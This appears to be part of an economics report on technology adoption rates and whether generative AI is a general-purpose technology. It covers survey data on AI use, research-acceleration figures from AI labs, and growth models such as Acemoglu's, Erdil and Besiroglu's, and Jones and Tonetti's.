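### How the starting date changes the ranking

How fast a technology appears to spread can depend more on the starting date chosen than on the technology itself. This table changes only the starting date and keeps the date when each technology reached half of households.

| Technology | Early start | Years to half | Late start | Years to half |
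|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1894, wireless telegraph demonstrated | 37 | 1920, first commercial station | 11 |
| Television | 1911, first patent application | 42 | 1945, end of the wartime halt | 8 |
| Personal computer | 1975, Altair | 25 | 1981, IBM PC | 19 |
| Internet | 1969, the research network ARPANET | 32 | 1995, network opened to commercial traffic | 6 |
| Smartphone | 1994, IBM Simon | 18 | 2007, iPhone | 5 |

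The computer ranks second with the early dates and last with the late dates. Mixing early and late dates can reverse a comparison. The internet spread six times as fast as radio if radio starts in 1894 and the internet in 1995, but radio spread almost three times as fast as the internet if the starting dates are 1920 and 1969.

According to a famous comparison from the 1990s, radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, television took 13 and the internet took four. Gisle Hannemyr traced the comparison in *The Internet as Hyperbole* to a 1997 graph by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which the US Department of Commerce summarized in a sentence the following year. The graph implied that only 28% of Americans used radio in 1960, but 94% of households had a radio that year.

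Hannemyr counted from the year each technology settled into its lasting commercial form, which was 1920 for radio, 1945 for television and 1989 for the internet. Ten years later, radio had about 56 million American users, television 80 million and the internet 79 million. Radio and television had reached nearly half of the population by then, while the internet had reached less than 30%. His method counts everyone in a household as a user, which probably overstates internet use.

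Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017) combines at least 16 sources, including a study of container shipping, so two of its curves may not measure the same thing.

### Surveys of generative AI

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the spread of generative AI with that of the PC and the internet. The researchers surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024, using questions modelled on those the Census Bureau asked about computers in 1984. They measured each technology's spread from its first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC in 1981, the commercial internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. They based these choices partly on ChatGPT's answers.

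| Technology | Years since start | Share of people using it | Share of workers using it for work | Share of people using it outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 3 | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Internet | 2 | 20% | not known | not known |
| Generative AI | 2 | 40% | 27% | 34% |

Generative AI was well ahead overall but only about level with the computer at work. The published version of the paper raised the estimate for late 2024 to 45% of adults and concluded that AI had spread faster than the computer at work too.

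How fast a technology appears to spread also depends on the starting date. Bick and colleagues note that counting from 1977, when three popular models went on sale, would make the computer's spread look slower. An earlier start would do the same for AI. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020, when few people knew of it, just as few knew of the Altair computer in 1975. Counting from 2020, generative AI took about four years to reach 40% of adults. The internet took about five years from 1995 to reach that level, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), so AI's lead shrinks to about a year.

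In the researchers' quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the share of working-age adults using generative AI passed half in the second quarter of 2025, about five years after the first sales of GPT-3 and two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. It reached 62% a year later. From either starting date, generative AI reached half of working-age adults faster than any technology in the first-sale table reached half of households.

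### Trying a tool and using it every day

These surveys count anyone who says they use generative AI, however rarely. The next table adds stricter measures from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

| Who | What they use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64, May 2026 | Generative AI for any purpose | 62% | St. Louis Fed |
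| Workers aged 18 to 64, May 2026 | Generative AI for their job | 45% | St. Louis Fed |
| Employees, August 2026 | AI at work, a few times a year or more | 53% | Gallup |
| Employees, August 2026 | AI at work, a few times a week or more | 32% | Gallup |
| Employees, August 2026 | AI at work, daily | 16% | Gallup |
| Firms, end of 2025 | AI in the business | 18% | Allen |

Fewer than a third of the employees who use AI at work use it every day. Daily use is growing, however, and was 12% in the autumn of 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it weekly but only a quarter use it daily, which would make daily users about 15% of working-age adults. It also notes that use at work fell in one of three recent surveys and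 kept growing in the other two.

AI use is also uneven across occupations and tasks. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but there are very few tasks for which most workers use it. About 87% of computer scientists use it, compared with 5% of animal caretakers. The St. Louis Fed researchers found that people who had used it for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks, so workers may use it more widely as they gain experience.

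Estimates of AI adoption by firms range from 18% to 78%, depending on what the survey measures. The 18% comes from a Census Bureau survey of businesses. The 78% comes from a survey of executives, reported by TechInformed, and is the share of the labour force working at firms that have adopted AI. Suppose a town has one company with 91 employees and nine one-person businesses. If only the large company uses AI, 10% of firms have adopted it, but 91% of the town's workers are at a firm that has. Executives may also count small trials that other surveys would leave out.

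In a survey of senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026, firms in most of the countries expected their use of generative AI to fall over the next three years. Such forecasts are weak evidence, but they do not suggest that adoption will keep rising at its recent pace.

### Adoption and the pace of invention

Generative AI could spread quickly because earlier technologies had already spread. In 2022 about 97% of working-age Americans lived in a household with internet access, so developers could offer ChatGPT to all of them without laying cables or selling devices. Telephone companies, by contrast, had to run a wire to each home. *Technology Review* suggested in 2012 that the telephone and electricity spread so slowly because they needed this kind of wiring (quoted in *Smart Phones and Tablets Might Be Spreading Faster Than Any Technologies*, 2012).

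Price probably mattered too. A family that wanted to try a computer in 1984 had to buy one, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. Employers usually paid for computers at work, and the first estimates of computer and AI use at work were close. At home, where people bought their own computers, AI use was about seven times as common as computer use had been. Price cannot be the whole explanation, because families also had less use for a computer in 1984.

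In a 2004 study, Comin and Hobijn found that technologies had spread across countries much faster since the Second World War. They attributed this to countries becoming more alike in education, government, openness to trade and use of earlier technologies, none of which requires faster invention.

Fast adoption doesn't show that a technology is important. In the Pietist Schoolman's figures, the video recorder took two years to go from 10% to 50% of American homes, the microwave oven took five, and electricity took 14.

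## AI as the next general-purpose technology

Under Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria, a general-purpose technology is widely used, keeps improving, and makes further inventions possible. These criteria are a more direct test of generative AI than the speed of its adoption, which does not settle whether it qualifies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the criteria and concluded that AI appears to meet all three. They also expect AI to raise productivity for many years, but meeting the criteria does not guarantee this. The laser arguably meets them too, and it caused no economic upheaval.

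### Testing AI against the criteria

In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated how widely people could use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. For each task in an occupation, they asked whether a model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took. They estimated that about 80% of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks met this test, and 19% had jobs in which at least half did. Avi Goldfarb and colleagues had searched online job advertisements for early signs of a general-purpose technology, and judged machine learning and related data skills relatively likely to become one.

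Both studies were about AI's potential, but surveys have since found people using it in most occupations, though for a minority of their tasks. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among American executives and calls adoption "widespread but shallow". AI therefore meets the criterion of breadth much as electric motors did around 1900, when many industries used them but they supplied only 5% of factory power.

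AI is also improving quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. A point has no fixed meaning outside the index, so these figures don't measure how much more useful the models became.

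Efficiency is easier to interpret. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone triple models' efficiency each year, which implies a doubling time of under eight months. The doubling time was almost two years for integrated circuits, which were among the fastest-improving technologies that Singh and colleagues compared.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers to track how well a model predicts text. Researchers take a passage the model has not seen, record the probability it gave to each next word or part of a word, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower score is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the latest models. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to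 the correct next word or part of a word rose from about 37% to 40% and then to over 45%.

These small steps greatly changed what the models could do. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year when it upgraded one model to a score of about 0.76. It then got answers to long-standing questions one after another, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so a smooth improvement curve is a poor guide to when AI will become useful for a particular job.

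### From proving theorems to doing research

Carollo and colleagues list further inventions around AI: coding assistants, search tools and specialised chips. These are to AI roughly what the washing machine and the transformer were to electricity. But AI may also do some of the inventing. Michael Barr, in *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, calls this possibility an "invention in the method of invention", meaning one that makes research itself more efficient.

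Mathematics provides the clearest evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, while working with the company's model Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reported his announcement and a prediction by Meta's head of AI that AI could soon contribute more than people to progress in nearly every field.

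Such results show that AI can answer questions that experts had long failed to answer. They are weaker evidence about research in general, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it. A model can try thousands of approaches and quickly discard the failures, while someone testing a drug or a battery has to wait for the experiment. Even research done on a computer can be hard to judge automatically. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a test in which AI systems were asked to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

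AI companies' own laboratories provide a test between these extremes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents, AI programs that work through many steps on their own, completed tasks that researchers gave them. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. Researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved, so the increase does not measure the agents' progress alone. Success depended heavily on the kind of work.

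| Task in AI research | Estimated share that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

OpenAI's researchers say the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people, though some who worked on the initial training stage said they had developed solutions together with an agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such company data to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark-based forecasts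 imply, partly because benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer.

By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each OpenAI researcher every day, up from 0.5. Yet progress on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index was only 17% faster than on Epoch's. Comparing effort with results in this way gives only a rough idea of how much research has sped up, because the two rates cover different periods and new ideas take months to reach a finished model. Pachocki's measure, by contrast, improved much faster in 2026 than before, which he attributes mainly to earlier research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

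OpenAI had warned in September, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that overall progress would probably lag behind the company's measures of activity. If agents take over the easy tasks, researchers spend more of their day on the hard ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that computing power may also become scarce. AI already makes research more productive, which satisfies the third criterion, but no measurement yet shows that it has greatly accelerated research as a whole.

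### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise national output in two ways that are easy to confuse. Companies' spending on data centres adds to demand straight away, and people who use AI may produce more per hour. Only an increase in output per hour is comparable to what electric motors did for factories.

The AI building boom is large, but its effect on American output so far is small. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection that the boom will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of American output a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the central bank's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data centre investment had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra investment had reached 1.3%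 of output. About 1 percentage point of this went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output, so the investment raised output by only about 0.3%. The rise in share prices that came with the boom made people richer and led them to spend more, bringing the total effect to about 0.6%.

Slow Boring's *The AI boom is propping up the whole economy* (2025) cites Furman's earlier remark that computing equipment and software accounted for over 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025, but points out that growth would not have been zero without the boom. The 90% figure compares the growth of one kind of spending with total growth, without subtracting imports or allowing for what people would otherwise have done with the money.

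Neither figure measures gains from using AI, but the investment does show that companies expect them. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The paper uses this spending to infer how large a productivity boom the firms must expect. But investors in railways and telecommunications also had high expectations, and some lost their money.

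Economists disagree about whether AI's productivity gains have begun to appear. In March 2026, Alex Imas thought a large upward revision to American productivity figures showed the first signs of these gains (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). Carollo and colleagues concluded a few months later that AI's effect on national productivity was still small, and that the recent pickup mostly had causes that predate generative AI. In November, Furman called the signs "debatable and not large". The timing supports the sceptics, because a pickup that began before people used generative AI needs another explanation. The case for AI would be stronger if productivity were rising most in the industries that use it most, as happened with computers in the 1990s.

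Company surveys are consistent with both views. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported that AI had raised productivity, but the gains they perceived were larger than those that could be measured from their firms' results. Even real time savings would be hard to see in national data. If 45% of workers used AI and each saved 2% of their working time, output per hour would rise by 0.9%. Spread over three years, this would add 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, well within its normal variation.

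### The comparison with electricity

One explanation for the small effect is that businesses have not yet reorganised around AI, as factories had to reorganise around electric motors. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, suggests that AI could follow Brynjolfsson and colleagues' J-curve, with measured productivity dipping before it rises. It also notes that AI firms' demand for chips and power has already raised prices, including those of consumer electronics.

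Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools that people controlled. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable.

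Kapoor and colleagues, including Rishi Bommasani, now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the slower pace at which people and organisations change will determine how fast society changes. For example, if AI designs promising drugs in days instead of years, patients still have to wait for clinical trials, which take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues treat such obstacles as problems to work on, asking for example what prevents more testing by computer simulation.

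This argument fits the evidence well so far. It explains how models can solve long-standing problems in mathematics while national productivity barely changes. But the historical evidence for it is limited. Rinehart (2026), testifying to a Senate committee, cited electrification, which was not complete in American factories until the 1940s. Krugman thinks the short-lived boom in information technology is an equally important precedent. That boom suggests that productivity gains may not last, even when they follow a long delay.

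AI also differs from the electric motor in ways that could shorten the delay. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs. People had to redesign factories around the motor, but AI agents can rewrite a company's software themselves and may learn to plan its reorganisation. Agents cannot so easily change the law or persuade patients to trust a new drug, so the delay may shrink much more in software than in medicine.

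### A small share of tasks

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast, that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would change in that time by the average cost saving on those tasks. Data from Eloundou and colleagues implied that AI could affect about 20% of work by value, and he assumed that using AI would be profitable for only 23% of this, or 4.6% of the total. With an average saving of about 14%, the gain would be 0.046 × 0.14, or about 0.64%.

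Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. His method multiplies the share of tasks that AI changes by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI changed 20% of tasks and saved 30% on each, for example, productivity would rise 6% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method but disputed some of Acemoglu's inputs, and obtained about 0.7 points a year. The method is sound for cost savings on existing tasks, but the result depends almost entirely on the two inputs.

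Events since 2024 have undermined Acemoglu's inputs more than his forecast. AI agents now complete long programming tasks that no model could do when he wrote, and almost half of American workers use generative AI for their jobs, so 4.6% looks too low for a full decade. The small measured effect on productivity is still compatible with his forecast, but also with much larger gains that arrive late. His calculation deliberately leaves out new products and faster research, the main reasons other economists expect much faster growth.

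### AI as a growing population of researchers

Davidson argues that AI could restore Kremer's feedback between population and ideas, which broke down as families became smaller. A richer economy can build more computers even if people do not have more children. Roodman's projection of infinite output by 2047 depends on something like this replacing population growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, set out the mathematics. In an economy where AI can do all the work, output is

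*Y* = *AK*^β,

where *A* is technology, *K* is capital, including the computers that run the AI, and β measures how much output rises when there is more capital. Human labour does not appear because the economy no longer depends on it. Ideas still get harder to find. From Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that technology eventually rises by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%, when research effort doubles.

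Now suppose that the economy doubles both its capital and its research effort. Output rises by a factor of

2^(β + 0.32).

If this factor is greater than 2, the economy can more than double its inputs the next time, and growth accelerates. This happens whenever β is above 0.68. Capital earns roughly a third of income today, so a β of about 1/3 is reasonable while people do the rest of the work. Doubling inputs then raises output by only 57%, which is too little for another doubling, so the theory predicts slow growth. If AI does all the work, more computers also mean more workers, so β is close to 1. Output then grows to about two and a half times its previous level, and the same theory predicts explosive growth.

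Erdil and Besiroglu also show that output could soar without any new ideas, if companies could manufacture digital workers as productive as the average American. Growth would exceed 30% a year if each one cost no more than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. With savings of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. They estimated the actual cost at about the same figure, by dividing a guess at the brain's computing power by the performance of computer hardware per dollar. The agreement is weak evidence, since nobody knows the brain's computing power at all precisely, and the calculation assumes software as efficient as the brain. It does show that explosive growth would not require impossibly cheap machines.

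If world output grew 30% a year, it would double every 2.6 years. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. They reported Davidson's tentative estimate as 30%, assuming that sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land or energy, and found none decisive. They thought regulation could prevent explosive growth, but probably only if countries coordinated for a long time despite strong reasons to defect. They also complained that people who expected bottlenecks rarely calculated how much growth those bottlenecks would still allow.

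### How bottlenecks hold back growth

Charles Jones, whose earlier model linked growth to the number of researchers, has since made that calculation with Christopher Tonetti. A bottleneck, or weak link, is a task that limits overall output however well people or machines do everything else. Jones (2026) gives the example of computers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. We each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people did in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can solve equations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth solving.

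Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, represent the economy as a large number of tasks, which combine into output as

*Y* = (Σ αᵢ*Y*ᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Here *Y*ᵢ is the amount of each task and αᵢ its importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the exponent inside the brackets is negative. A task that machines perform in infinite amounts then contributes zero to the sum, but the other tasks keep the sum above zero, so output stays finite.

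If machines became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share *s* of output, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table gives Jones and Tonetti's results for software, which is about 2% of American output, and for all cognitive work that people could do at a computer, which they estimate is about a third.

| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
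|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti's preferred value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. At that value, perfectly automating a third of the economy raises output by less than a fifth. This simple calculation understates the gain because it leaves displaced workers idle. In their full model, workers move to tasks that machines cannot do, and automation also speeds up the production of ideas, which leads to more automation.

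Growth accelerates in the full model, but slowly. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and eventually take over every task, income becomes infinite around 2060. If machines can never do 5% of tasks, perfecting the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6, as much as 65 years of growth at 2%. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include caring for a confused patient at night and rewiring an old building.

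Jones and Tonetti support the model with history. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Progress came mainly from giving machines more kinds of work. This is good evidence against expecting an explosion in growth from better software alone. But nobody keeps records of how many tasks firms automate, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate the rate. With that estimate and their preferred σ, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

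Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that the model contains nothing specific to AI. A new idea in the model improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies would have strong incentives to direct research at whatever task was holding them back. AI could also help people do those tasks better instead of replacing them. An electrician with an AI adviser, for example, might rewire a building faster. Slow growth in human labour limits economic growth in the model, yet it includes no digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

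*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation that allows for very fast growth, includes some bottlenecks but leaves out regulation that reserves certain jobs for people. It also uses one fixed number for how well AI work and human work combine, although this probably varies between tasks and over time. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, instead disputes Jones's timing. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

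The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether machines will eventually do everything, and how soon. Jones and Tonetti also predict an explosion once the last weak link is automated, and Erdil and Besiroglu's argument depends on AI that can replace people in nearly all work, including physical work. The bottleneck objection is strong if AI remains confined to computers, but if capable robots become cheap, bottlenecks mainly delay the explosion. OpenAI's figures are evidence of bottlenecks for now, since agents did very well at some parts of research and failed at most attempts at others. But success rates doubled in seven months, which does not suggest a permanent barrier.

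### Different views of history

Erdil and Besiroglu use much the same theory of growth as Jones and Tonetti, and both pairs rely on Bloom and colleagues' estimates of how much harder ideas are becoming to find. Their forecasts still differ widely. This supports Fisher and Severini, who argue that disputes over AI's future are less about the technology than about how people think history works. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it will. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is probable.

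Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions that no one can answer from knowledge of computing alone: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what path technology follows over the long term. The third includes the old dispute about whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off. Vernor Vinge said in 1983 that he was more certain of a coming singularity than of the technical processes that would produce it. Someone who argues this way starts from a conclusion about history and fits any particular technology into it.

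Fisher and Severini think strong transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument, because they need a favourable answer to each question. They also point out that belief in AI's transformative power can help bring the transformation about. If governments and companies think AI will transform the world whatever they do, each has a reason to build it first.

Their argument explains why technical experts disagree so widely, but it doesn't account for evidence that has arrived since they wrote in January 2025. AI's mathematical discoveries have partly answered the question about non-biological intelligence, at least for people who judge intelligence by results. Researchers can also measure which tasks agents complete and whether research speeds up. Whether weak links will persist or all disappear is still largely a judgement about history, because every past wave of automation left some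 tasks to people.

The sequence of general-purpose technologies gives little reason by itself to expect an explosion in growth. Jones observes that American growth has been stable at around 2% a year for 150 years, a period that includes electricity, cars, computers and the internet. Productivity growth sped up and slowed down within that time, but no new technology permanently raised the growth rate. If AI is another general-purpose technology like these, we would expect it to help keep growth near 2%, perhaps with a few faster decades. Even this would be important, because the number of human researchers can't keep rising quickly forever.

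But none of the earlier technologies could do research without people. Electric light let scientists work at night and computers did their calculations, but the number of people looking for new ideas still depended on population and schooling. If AI can fully replace researchers, population growth, which sped up invention over thousands of years, may be a better precedent than those technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish the claim that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology from the claim that it will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Evidence for the first claim, such as wide use and rapid improvement, does not establish the second.

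Economists can learn most from past technologies about the obstacles that AI shares with them, such as expensive equipment, unsuitable buildings, cautious managers and laws written for older methods, and least about what happens when a technology improves its own successor. They have only models and a few months of data on that question, and the data come from the companies building AI, which choose which figures to publish.
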